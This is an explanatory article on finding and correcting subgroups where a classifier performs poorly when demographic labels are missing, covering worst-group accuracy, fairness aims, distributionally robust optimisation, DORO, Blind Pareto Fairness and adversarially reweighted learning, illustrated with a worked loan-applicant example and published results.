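# Finding where a model performs poorly when group labels are missing

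## What averages hide, and why group labels are missing

A machine-learning model can give the right answer for most people and still fail often for one part of the population. Auditors usually look for such failures by comparing the model's scores across groups defined by sex, ethnicity, age or some other trait. To do this, they need a *group label* for each person or example in the data, which records the group it belongs to. In many settings, nobody has these labels. Researchers have therefore built methods that search for subsets of the data where a model does badly without using group labels, and other methods that retrain the model or repair the data once such a subset is found.

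The gap between a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy in a subgroup can be large. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays. Its accuracy on 22,281 test images was 87%, and it was nearly the same for men (88%) and women (87%). A clustering algorithm then divided the same images into fifteen unannotated subgroups, and in one of them accuracy was 61%. The model labeled almost every image in that subgroup as cardiomegaly, so it caught 98% of the true cases but correctly ruled out the condition in only 2% of the others. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis models, found a similar drop on one collection of photographs, from 92.34% overall to 65.91% in the worst subgroup.

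### How training produces a good average

A *classifier* is a function that takes the recorded information about a case (its *features*) and returns one of a fixed set of answers. For a lender, the features might be income, past debts and home district, and the answers "will repay" and "will default". Each past case also comes with the right answer, called its *label*, which is different from a group label. A *loss* function measures how wrong the classifier's output is. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Most training uses a smoother one, such as the log loss. If the classifier gives probability *p* to the right answer, the log loss is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1.

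Developers fit the classifier on *training* data, use *validation* data to choose between versions of it, and hold back *test* data for the final score. A large neural network often fits its training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors there to find. For that reason, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) searches for failures in separate validation data.

Ordinary training, or *average-loss training* (the literature calls it empirical risk minimisation, ERM), picks from a set *H* of possible classifiers the one with the lowest mean loss over the *n* training examples:

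h* = arg min over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the features of example *i*, yᵢ for its label and ℓ for the loss. Every example has the same weight, 1/n, so a group's influence grows with its size. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes the result as a good average and poor performance for minorities.

### A thousand loan applicants

Suppose a lender tests a classifier on 1,000 applicants whose loans have ended. Of these, 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B, an ethnic minority, but the lender has no record of each applicant's group.

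| Applicants | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Group B | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| District 7 and "repaid" | 120 | 42 | 35% |
| – of these, in A | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| – of these, in B | 70 | 36 | 51% |
| Everybody else | 880 | 43 | 4.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% |

The lender can compute the last row, an average accuracy of 91.5%, which looks fine. It could also compute the row for people in district 7 with the label "repaid", if it thought to look there. It cannot compute the rows for A and B. An error among the people who repaid is a wrong prediction of default, so the classifier would have led the lender to turn away those 42 people even though they repaid their loans.

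Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 examples, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and its error rate is 5% in A and 40% in B. Its average error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. If a change to the classifier corrects ten errors in A but adds nine in B, average accuracy rises from 91.5% to 91.6%, while accuracy in B falls from 60% to 51%. Training that minimises average error on data with these proportions would favour this change.

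### The worst group, and two ideas of what it is owed

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy in the group where it is lowest, here 60%. It depends heavily on which groups are listed. If the 70 members of B who live in district 7 and repaid are counted as a separate group, it falls to 49% with no change in the classifier. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a work on image datasets with built-in group biases, notes that adding groups can lower the figure but never raise it, and that when groups are small, a single hard one is enough to lower it. Its remedy is to score the few worst groups together. Chance also matters. If the 1,000 applicants are split at random into a hundred groups of ten, about five of those groups will have an accuracy of 70% or less.

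What a developer should aim for is a separate matter. *Parity* means equality between groups on some measure. Statistical parity is an equal share of approvals. Equal opportunity is an equal share of approvals among the people who would repay:

P(approve | repaid, group A) = P(approve | repaid, group B)

Both require the group label, since each side of the equation is a rate within one group. *Max-min fairness* drops the demand for equality, and the aim becomes to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics*, trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Their formal version picks the classifier

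h = arg max over h in H of min over groups a of Uₐ(h)

where Uₐ(h) is the expected accuracy (or some other benefit) of *h* in group *a*.

The same classifiers can rank in opposite order under these aims. Suppose the lender could replace its classifier, which has 95% accuracy in A and 60% in B, with one that has 93% and 75% or one that has 60% in both. The 60/60 classifier is best by parity in accuracy, although it leaves B's accuracy unchanged and lowers A's by 35 points. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off is called *levelling down*. The 93/75 classifier is best by max-min fairness. A 99/76 classifier would be better still by that standard, despite its wider gap, so max-min fairness will not satisfy anyone who thinks the gap itself is the injustice. Kenfack and colleagues recommend the max-min aim for medicine in particular, where making a model worse for some patients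 to equalise performance is unacceptable.

The literature sometimes conflates helping the worst-off group with parity between groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes Rawlsian fairness as improving the lot of the least advantaged group, but its formula rewards parity, because it minimises the variance of average benefit across groups. The 60/60 classifier has zero variance and so gets a perfect score.

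### Why nobody has the labels

Group labels are often missing because nobody collected them. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved by the FDA, the US regulator of medical products, in which fewer than 4% of devices came with any information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 1% came with information on socioeconomic factors.

Group labels are sometimes missing because the law restricts collecting them. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may not ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. For home loans, the lender generally must ask. It may also ask as part of a formal self-test of its own compliance if it tells applicants that they need not answer. A bank can therefore have group labels for its mortgages but none for its car loans. European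 data protection law also restricts records of ethnicity and religion. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), a study of practitioners who try to obtain such data, noted that it was unclear which exemptions might apply to fairness checks.

Even where asking is legal, many people do not answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of about 6% of its US members. Those members volunteered it in a survey, so they may well differ from the other 94%. People who apply for a mortgage online can also opt out of giving this information (Fortune, 2024). In response, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a non-profit, drops every record without demographic data when it calculates each race's share of loans. This is safe only if people who don't answer resemble those who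 do.

Applicants recorded as declining to give demographic information were not always asked for it. In 2023 the CFPB ordered Bank of America to pay $12 million for routinely failing to ask mortgage applicants the demographic questions and then reporting that they had chosen not to respond. A small set of outlier lenders accounts for 79% of the mortgage records from 2018 to 2022 that lack demographic information.

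Even with better forms and looser laws, group labels would still be missing where nobody foresaw which groups would matter. Images and text don't come with a list of their traits. The X-ray collection that Bissoto and colleagues used is unusually well annotated, with more than 80 recorded factors. Yet pacemakers were a defining feature of one of the worst subgroups (76% accuracy), and only 200 of the test images had pacemaker annotations. Two other subgroups had similar recorded profiles, but their accuracy differed by six points for reasons that the annotations could not explain. For text, Wang and colleagues give the example of dialect, which may matter more than any legal category when somebody audits a classifier of toxic language.

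### Deleting the trait does not help

A classifier can disadvantage an ethnic group even if the lender never records ethnicity, because it can use *proxies*, recorded features that are statistically tied to an unrecorded trait. This is the usual objection to *fairness through unawareness*, the idea that a classifier is fair if it isn't given the sensitive trait. Kenfack and colleagues give the standard example of the postcode, since people of the same origin tend to live in the same neighbourhoods, and a less obvious one from hiring, where the age at which somebody began to program correlates with gender. In the loan example, at least 70 of the 100 members of B live in district 7, so a classifier that uses the district can mark all of those members down without a column for ethnicity. The lender could delete the district too, but proxies often carry real information about the outcome, so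 removing them often lowers accuracy.

The classifier can also perform worse on B without any proxies. Suppose that in A people with steady wages repay more reliably than people with irregular incomes, while in B the two repay equally well. The single rule with the lowest mean loss will then be close to the rule that fits A, because A supplies nine-tenths of the data. Deleting the trait doesn't fix this and may make it worse, because it removes the one feature that would have let the classifier treat the two patterns differently. It also leaves the lender unable to measure the gap between the groups.

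The law may not treat such a gap as discrimination, and the rules for US lending have recently changed. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the CFPB published a rule in April 2026, due to take effect that July, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no liability for "disparate impact". Disparate impact occurs when a practice that appears neutral disadvantages one group more than others.

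### Protected group, slice, cluster, high-loss set

Writers on this subject run together four things that a search might turn up, and much confusion follows from it.

A *protected group* consists of people who share a trait that discrimination law covers. For US credit, these traits include race or colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, according to *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the manual that the FDIC, a bank regulator, writes for its examiners. Membership doesn't depend on a model's errors. In the example, B is a protected group and would still be one if the classifier made no errors on its members.

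A *slice* is a subset whose members share a property that a person can understand, such as living in district 7 and having repaid. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* gives a formal condition for a slice *S* to count as an error slice:

E[loss | S] > E[loss] + ε

In words, the mean loss inside the slice must exceed the mean loss over everybody by more than a chosen threshold ε, and the slice should be as coherent as possible. With errors as the loss, the district 7 slice meets the loss condition for any ε below 0.35 − 0.085 = 0.265. Anyone with the lender's records can list its members. The slice is not the same as group B, because 50 of its 120 members are in A and 30 members of B are outside it. How closely the subsets that methods find in real data match protected groups is an empirical question. Because the slice depends on the outcome, the lender can use it to audit past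 loans but cannot tell whether a new applicant falls in it.

A *cluster* is a set of examples that lie close together in some numerical description of the data. A cluster need not have a high error rate or a property that anyone could name. Of the fifteen clusters in the X-ray study, the best had an accuracy of 92%, and several could be described only in part, with "unknown" written for the rest.

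The *high-loss examples* are the cases that the model gets most wrong. In the loan data these include the 85 errors, 45 of which are in A. Accuracy among the errors is 0% by definition, so that score is no evidence that the classifier performs badly for any group. Recorded outcomes also contain mistakes (*label noise*), so the classifier may have been right in some of the 85 cases. Kenfack and colleagues warn that a method that treats the misclassified examples as the least advantaged group may fail the people who really are disadvantaged and become highly sensitive to outliers.

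The neutral term for whatever a method picks out as badly served is a *found subset*.

### No labels, few labels, guessed labels

Kenfack and colleagues sort the research by whether the group labels are missing, noisy, private (usable only under some privacy protection) or replaced by proxies. Wang and colleagues separate methods for completely missing labels from methods for partially missing ones, then divide them by technique into six families. For somebody checking a model, the two schemes reduce to three cases: no group labels, a few labels, or only guesses at them.

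When only a few people have labels, the common approach is to train a second model to predict the trait and use its predictions for everyone else. Kenfack and colleagues report that this can work when the labelled people come from the same distribution as everyone else, though true labels still do better. Volunteers are unlikely to meet that condition. The LinkedIn team tried to correct statistically for who had answered its survey, but gave up on the approach because the estimated gaps were in the right direction but their size was hard to estimate accurately.

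LinkedIn's actual system guesses members' race or ethnicity using a standard formula, which takes a member's surname and location and returns probabilities over six racial and ethnic categories, based on US census tables. A member with a probability of 0.7 for some group counts as 0.7 of a person in that group's average, rather than being assigned to a single category. The survey answers, with noise added for privacy, supplement the guesses. Poor guesses can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is.

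Without any group labels, an auditor cannot train a predictor of the trait and has only the features, the outcomes and a record of the model's errors. The usual aim in this setting is max-min fairness. Wang and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether pursuing it also brings protected groups closer to parity. It did not in some experiments, but it improved certain parity measures in others. Most of the methods described below assume no group labels, and their designers must decide what counts as a group before looking for the one on which the model performs worst.

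## The worst-off fraction of the data, whoever is in it

In the broadest sense, a group is any set of examples that makes up at least a chosen share α of the data. Its members need not have anything in common. If the lender in the loan example sets α to one tenth, any set of 100 or more applicants could be the neglected group, including group B.

Protecting that many sets at once sounds hopeless, but it takes a single calculation. Sort everybody by loss and average the worst tenth. No other set of 100 people can have a higher mean loss, and no larger set can either, so this average is an upper limit on the mean loss in group B, whoever belongs to it. Its name, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), comes from finance, where investors use it for the average of their worst outcomes. The usual formula is

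CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) · mean of max(ℓ − η, 0) }

where ℓ is the loss on an example and η is a threshold. At the best choice of η, a share α of the examples have losses above it. *Worst-fraction training* minimises this quantity, or a close relative of it, instead of the mean loss. The literature calls it *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), because it minimises the loss under the worst of many data distributions close to the observed one.

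### From an unknown mixture to a threshold

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, applied the idea to fairness without group labels. They assume that each person comes from one of K groups, so the population is a mixture:

P = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_K P_K

Here P_k is the distribution of cases in group *k*, and α_k is the group's share. The developer sees only samples from P and doesn't know the shares, which group each sample belongs to, or the number of groups, K. The aim is still to keep the mean loss R_k low in the group *k* where it is highest.

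Their solution is to surround P with alternatives. Each alternative Q contains the same people as P, but some of them count for more and others for less. If *w* is a person's weight in Q relative to P, the *chi-square divergence* measures how drastic the reweighting is:

D(Q‖P) = mean over P of (w − 1)²

The alternative distributions with a divergence of at most *r* from P form a ball of radius *r* around P. R_dro(r) is the model's highest mean loss on any of them.

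Each real group is itself a reweighting of the population. It multiplies the weight of its own members by at most 1/α_k and reduces everybody else's. For a group of up to half the population, *w* − 1 therefore never exceeds 1/α_k − 1 in size, which puts the group inside the ball of radius (1/α_k − 1)². Since the worst case over the ball is at least as bad as any one case inside it,

R_k ≤ R_dro(r_k), with r_k = (1/α_k − 1)²

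For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the radius is 81. The developer only has to guess the population share of the smallest group worth protecting.

Nobody could try all these reweightings one by one. A standard result turns the worst case into another formula with a threshold:

R_dro = min over η of { η + C · √(mean of max(ℓ − η, 0)²) }

where C depends only on the smallest share. This gives a simple rule for training: pick η, ignore every loss below it, and minimise the mean of the squared excess above it. With η at 1, an applicant with a log loss of 0.1 contributes nothing, one with a loss of 2 contributes 1, and one with a loss of 3 contributes 4. Developers can tune η like any other setting and leave the rest of their training code almost unchanged.

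The bound is close to the truth when losses differ a lot between groups and little within them. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must choose one number to represent two groups, with 90% of people near −1 and 10% near +1. If the loss is the distance to that number, ordinary training picks about −1. Worst-fraction training picks a number close to 0, about equally far from both groups.

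### When badly served users leave

The 2018 work was also about what happens when a company retrains its model on the people who still use it. If a speech recogniser often mishears a minority accent, some of those speakers give up on it, the next version has less of their speech to learn from, and it serves the remaining ones worse. In the formal model, the expected number of users from group *k* in the next round is

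λ_k(next) = λ_k(now) · ν(R_k) + b_k

where ν is the fraction who stay, which falls as their loss rises, and b_k is the number of newcomers.

Under this rule, two groups that start out equal in size can become unequal. Suppose that half the users are at −1 and half at +1, that the model is the mean of all users, and that the loss is the squared distance from it. The mean is 0, everybody has a loss of 1, and with ν(R) = e^(−R) about 37% of each group stay. If the +1 group grows to 55% by chance, the mean moves to 0.1 and the losses become 0.81 for the larger group and 1.21 for the smaller, so 44% of the larger group stay but only 30% of the smaller. After equal numbers of newcomers join each group, the larger group has about 55.5% of the users. The mean keeps moving toward +1 in later rounds until the model is at the mean of that group.

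Hashimoto and colleagues show that, in general, a balance between equal groups is unstable if the groups' losses are too sensitive to small changes in the mix. The limit on sensitivity depends on how users react to loss. In the example, the sensitivity is 4 and the limit is about 3.4, so the balance is unstable. In their simulation of three groups, the only stable outcomes under ordinary training had one group dominating the others, but worst-fraction training made equal shares the only stable outcome. They also prove that no group will shrink below a chosen share if its loss stays under a certain limit. That limit depends on how users respond to errors, and they concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

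*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a recommender with a popular and a niche class of users. It derives a threshold for the popular class's share, above which the niche class eventually leaves altogether. In the baseline simulation the threshold was 35%, so even an equal split ended with the niche users gone. If the two classes' features are far enough apart for one model to serve both, everybody stays. In logs of about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform, close to half of the users with mainly niche tastes stopped using the service, against a quarter of those with mainly popular tastes. That fits the feedback argument, though niche listeners could also have left for reasons unrelated to the recommendations.

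### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method in a user study of a system that suggests the next word as a person types. The training data were 366,361 tweets, which earlier research had sorted by estimated demographic group into African-American English and Standard American English. They built five training sets, with 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90% of the tweets in African-American English. They trained two systems on each set, one with average-loss training and one with worst-fraction training.

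They then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected 1,000 responses, 50 for each combination of system and dialect. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one dialect using one system, then rated how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. Running the service live over many rounds would have cost too much, so the researchers fed these answers into the user model above and simulated who would leave.

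For African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 with average-loss training to 4.0 with worst-fraction training, and the share of users who would keep using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English.

These results are encouraging for a method that never saw the dialect labels, but they are limited evidence about real users. The workers typed in an assigned dialect, which was not necessarily their own, and "leaving" was only an answer they gave on a form. The satisfaction question asked how happy they were with the task as a whole. Workers' comments also suggested that they valued good completions of slang more than those of common words, a preference that the training loss does not capture.

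### The worst hundred applicants

The lender's classifier makes 85 errors on 1,000 applicants. Its worst tenth by error therefore contains all 85 misjudged applicants and 15 it judged correctly, for an error rate of 85%. This is a valid upper bound on the error rate in group B, but it is more than twice the true rate of 40%. The worst tenth also represents B poorly, because 45 of its 85 errors come from group A.

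The chi-square version gives an even looser bound here. Putting all the weight on the 85 errors gives a divergence of 1/0.085 − 1, or about 10.8, far inside the radius of 81. The worst-case error rate is therefore 100%, as it would be for any classifier that errs on more than about 1.2% of applicants. This is partly because the formula gives a larger radius than group B requires. Group B's own divergence from the population is 9, but even a ball of that radius would give a bound of 92%, which is still not much use.

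The bound doesn't always fall when B's error rate falls, so its looseness can do harm. As long as there are fewer than 100 errors, the error rate in the worst tenth is the number of errors divided by 100, whichever group they are in. The alternative classifier with 93% accuracy in A and 75% in B, the one chosen under max-min fairness, makes 63 errors in A and 25 in B. That is 88 in total, so its worst tenth has an error rate of 88%. By this measure the lender should keep the old classifier, even though its accuracy in B is 15 points lower.

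*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves this in general. When the loss only counts errors, the worst-case risk over such a ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their average error, until the worst-case risk reaches 100% and no longer distinguishes them. Developers train with smoother losses, such as the log loss, which can change the order because confident errors count for more than narrow ones. That may help B if the classifier's errors on B are the confident ones. But Hu and colleagues also show that ordinary training could also reach any solution on which worst-fraction training settles, if it used a steeper loss, which penalizes bad errors more heavily in whichever group they occur.

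Hashimoto and colleagues knew of this problem. They warned against using their method for loans, as in the example above, or for criminal justice or admissions, where the minority it implicitly protects may not be one that has suffered historical or social bias.

### Outliers and wrong labels

The main practical objection is that the worst fraction fills up with bad data. Suppose a clerk has recorded 20 repaid loans as defaults in a dataset of 1,000. A good classifier will confidently predict that these loans were repaid, so they will have some of the highest losses. They have little effect on average-loss training because they are only 2% of the data, but they can make up a fifth of the worst tenth.

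Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, showed that wrong labels can undermine methods that focus on the worst-off fraction of the data. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records for predicting reoffending, two such methods, CVaR and chi-square training, were unstable and did worse than ordinary training, even in the worst-served group. The researchers then repeatedly removed the 200 training cases with the highest loss and retrained, until 1,000 of the 5,049 cases were gone. Both methods became accurate and stable on the remaining data. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned data, ordinary training got only slightly worse, while the other two methods got much worse. The label-flipping result is better evidence than the removal result, because removing high-loss cases removes hard cases of every kind, perhaps including members of a neglected group.

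The remedy, also called DORO, first drops a small share ε of the examples with the highest losses in each training batch, then applies worst-fraction training to the rest. With ε at 2%, the lender would drop 20 applicants. If all 20 are errors, the worst tenth of the other 980 is 98 people, 65 of them errors. Dropping the 20 improves the training data if they were the clerk's mistakes, but if they were members of B, it removes half of B's errors from training. The lender cannot tell from the losses alone which has happened.

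On three datasets, Zhai and colleagues report the following accuracy in the worst-served group:

| Dataset | Average-loss training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO beat plain CVaR on all three datasets, but its gain over ordinary training was large only on CelebA. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the best version of each model. They tried several ways of choosing without these labels, found none satisfactory, and left the question open. On CelebA, DORO did best with α at 0.25, but the smallest group makes up only about 0.008 of the data. The guarantee at 0.25 does not cover groups that small, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

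Results can also be much worse than these. In a separate test on CivilComments, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that CVaR training reached a mean accuracy of 83.5% but an accuracy of only 23% on the worst of 16 groups.

### Blind Pareto Fairness and very small groups

Another weakness of the threshold rule is that it can make well-served people worse off without helping anyone, because it ignores everyone with a loss below η. *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* (Martinez, Bertran and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by requiring the classifier to also be *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no group could do better without another doing worse.

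The method is a repeated game between two procedures. One raises the weights of examples with high losses, subject to a fixed total weight that corresponds to the smallest group size, ρ. The other retrains the classifier on the reweighted data. Every example keeps at least a small weight, so the classifier is still trained to do well on the easy cases. Martinez and colleagues prove that dividing people into many groups of at least size ρ leads to the same worst-group loss as dividing them into two, the badly served and the rest, so the developer does not need to know how many groups exist.

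Their most important result concerns small values of ρ. For the log loss and another common loss, the Brier score, there is a critical size

ρ* = (number of possible answers) × mean over x of min over y of p(y | x)

below which the best solution is to give every answer the same probability in every case. With two possible answers, ρ* is twice the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve from the recorded features.

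The loan example shows why. Suppose that 8.5% is the lowest error rate achievable with the lender's records. About 85 applicants then have the less likely outcome for their features. Match each of them with an applicant who has similar features and the more likely outcome. These 170 people form a group in which the features carry no information about who repaid, so no classifier can beat a coin toss there. A lender that insists on protecting every set of 170 or fewer applicants therefore ends up with a coin toss for everybody. Group B has 100 members, so on this assumption worst-fraction training cannot guarantee protection for a group of B's size and still predict anything.

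Martinez and colleagues saw the same collapse in census records from the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000. With ρ at 15%, accuracy was between 51% and 54% in all four ethnic groups they list. With ρ at 45%, it was between 79% and 88%. Adversarial reweighting, a rival method, also fell towards chance accuracy when its search for groups was too flexible. Black people made up 9.6% of the data but only 5.6% of the worst-off 15%, while high earners made up 24% of the data and 51% of that subset. The search had mostly found people whose income was hard to predict, rather than a disadvantaged minority.

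### Outliers again, in 2025 and 2026

DORO and Blind Pareto Fairness are now five years old, and most of the newer work on worst-fraction training is about bad data. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves a limit on how far contaminated data can shift CVaR. The limit is proportional to 1/α, where α is the worst-off share of the data, so halving α doubles the limit. Contamination can therefore cause larger shifts when the target is a small group, which needs a small α.

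Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that methods related to CVaR are a poor starting point because they amplify extreme cases. They give an efficient algorithm whose error provably grows only with the square root of the contaminated share. However, it covers a simpler class of models and a different kind of neighbourhood, a *Wasserstein* ball. This ball contains the distributions that result from moving the records a limited average distance, and it may not include a hidden group.

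Wrong labels can lower worst-group accuracy even when group labels are available. Group DRO uses group labels in training to minimise the loss of the labelled group with the highest loss. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, fell from 90.6% to 52.2% when 30% of the labels were wrong.

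*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) is the closest successor to DORO. It adapts DORO to survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death. DORO can't be applied to these models directly because their loss compares patients with one another. Kim and colleagues measure performance with the C-index, roughly the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. In a simulation with a 90% majority, an 8% minority and 2% outliers, a standard model scored about 0.55 in the worse-served group. An earlier chi-square method was unstable, and so was their own method without outlier trimming. With trimming, their method reached about 0.70.

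On real breast cancer data with 2% artificial outliers, the new method scored 0.613 in the worst of four groups, compared with 0.574 for the chi-square method and 0.501 for a standard model. On a second dataset, it beat the standard model by only 0.013, which is less than the variation between runs.

Kim and colleagues also chose their settings without group labels, by picking those with the lowest loss on the worst fraction of the validation data. This is progress on the question DORO left open, but the breast cancer results are a reason for caution. In those results, the chi-square method had a slightly lower loss than the new method on the worst 5% of the test data, but performed less well on the worst group.

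## Groups that a simple function of the data can pick out

The people in the lender's worst tenth may have nothing in common except that the classifier got them wrong. One way to exclude such sets is to count a group only if a fairly simple rule can pick out its members from the lender's data. "District 7 and repaid" qualifies because two conditions identify all 120 people. The 20 loans that a clerk mislabelled don't qualify if the mistakes were random, because a rule that picked them out would be about as long as a list of the loans.

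Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, called such groups *computationally identifiable*. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, adapted the idea to training without group labels. Let F be a stated class of functions that take a person's features x and label y and return 0 or 1. A group S is computationally identifiable if F contains a function f for which

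f(x, y) = 1 exactly when (x, y) belongs to S

Which groups qualify depends on the class F. If F contains only rules with a single condition, the district 7 slice doesn't qualify. If F contains every possible function, and no two applicants have identical records, then every subset qualifies, including the 85 errors, and the definition is no stricter than the worst-off fraction. As Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, anyone could then accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified.

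No function of the data can pick out group B exactly unless some other feature separates 70 of its members from the 50 members of A with the same district and outcome. A weaker, practical hope is that a simple function can pick out a region where errors are common and the hidden group is over-represented. Proxies for group membership are useful here, although they defeat fairness through unawareness.

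### A learner and an adversary

Lahoti and colleagues call their method *adversarially reweighted learning* (ARL). It trains two models against each other. The learner is an ordinary classifier. The adversary takes the features and label of each training example and returns a score f between 0 and 1, which sets the example's weight:

λᵢ = 1 + n · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, yⱼ)

The two models take turns updating their parameters. The learner's updates lower the weighted loss, Σ λᵢℓᵢ, and the adversary's updates raise it by giving high scores where the learner's losses are high. But a simple adversary can't raise one applicant's weight without also raising the weights of applicants with similar records.

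Suppose the adversary gives a score of 0.9 to the 120 people in the district 7 slice and 0.1 to the other 880. The scores add up to 108 + 88 = 196. Each person in the slice has a weight of 1 + 1,000 × 0.9/196, or about 5.6, and everybody else has a weight of about 1.5. The slice's share of the total weight rises from 12% to 34%, and group B's share rises from 10% to 22%, although nobody knows who is in B. The 30 members of B outside the slice have less influence than under average-loss training, because their weight is 1.5 and the average is 2.

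The formula looks arbitrary, but it has a simple meaning. Put the weights into the training objective, divide by n, and the result is

mean loss + (Σ fᵢℓᵢ / Σ fᵢ)

The first term is the ordinary training loss, and the second is the average loss in the region the adversary picks out. The adversary therefore controls half of the total weight, however extreme its scores, and every example has a weight of at least 1. Without a limit like this, the adversary could raise the weighted loss indefinitely by increasing every weight.

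The adversary can be any neural network, and its complexity determines the class F. Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary did best on their datasets, which have between 7,215 and 40,701 people. A linear adversary multiplies each feature and the label by a number, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. It has so few numbers to adjust that it can hardly single out individuals. A more flexible adversary can learn which training cases have high losses, including cases with wrong labels, and ARL then becomes close to worst-fraction training. This probably explains the near-chance accuracy that Martinez and colleagues saw.

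A linear adversary can pick out people who meet two conditions at once, such as those in district 7 who repaid, but it can't isolate an either-or group, such as people who either repaid in district 7 or defaulted in any other district.

### Results on three datasets

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on the Adult income data, the COMPAS reoffending data and LSAC, where the task is to predict whether a law student passes the bar exam. They removed race and sex from the data and used them only to score the results for Black and white men and women. They chose all settings by overall performance, so ARL, unlike DORO, needed no group labels for validation.

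Their measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The figures are averages over ten runs, and the worst-fraction column shows results for the version tuned for overall AUC.

| Dataset and group | Average-loss training | Worst-fraction training | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, lowest group | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
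| Adult, smallest group | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| LSAC, lowest group | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| LSAC, smallest group | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS, lowest group | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |
| COMPAS, smallest group | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.785 |

ARL's big gain on Adult is for Black women, the smallest group. Worst-fraction training achieved most of the same gain, so the restriction to simple functions can't explain much of it. The restriction seems to matter more on LSAC and COMPAS, where worst-fraction training did much worse than ordinary training but ARL did not.

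The improvement on Adult is smaller than the rise from 0.867 to 0.881 suggests. Under ordinary training, no group had an average AUC below 0.875. The 0.867 is presumably an average of the lowest score in each run, and the scores for Black women varied a lot between runs. Under ARL, white men scored lowest, at 0.881, barely above their 0.879 under ordinary training. The gains on LSAC are about as large as the variation between runs. On COMPAS, ARL made the lowest-scoring group slightly worse off.

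On the Adult dataset, the adversary gave high weights to misclassified people, as intended, but also to every high earner, including those the learner had classified correctly. High earners are only 23% of the data, so ARL was partly correcting for a rare outcome. In another experiment that supports this, the AUC for Black women was 0.879 when the adversary's only inputs were race and sex. Adding the outcome label raised it to 0.907, and using the label with all the other features, but not race or sex, gave the 0.942 in the table.

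Having group labels doesn't guarantee a better result. Lahoti and colleagues also tried weighting each person by the inverse of their group's share of the data, which requires the labels. The lowest group's AUC was below ARL's on Adult (0.876) and LSAC (0.772), but above it on COMPAS (0.679). A model doesn't necessarily perform poorly on a small group, and inverse weighting raises the influence of the group's easy cases along with the hard ones.

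In another test, they flipped random labels in the Adult training data and measured the AUC for women. Worst-fraction training, set to protect any fifth of the data, did about as well as ARL until a fifth of the labels were wrong. Beyond that point, worst-fraction training got much worse, while ARL declined less. Random flips suit ARL because no simple function can find them. But if clerks made most of their mistakes in one district, the mistakes would form an identifiable region, and the adversary would raise their weight.

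These results don't show that ARL would reduce the lender's wrongful refusals, because AUC measures only how a classifier ranks people within a group. If a classifier lowered the score of every applicant in B by the same amount, the AUC in B would stay the same, but the lender would turn away more of B's members.
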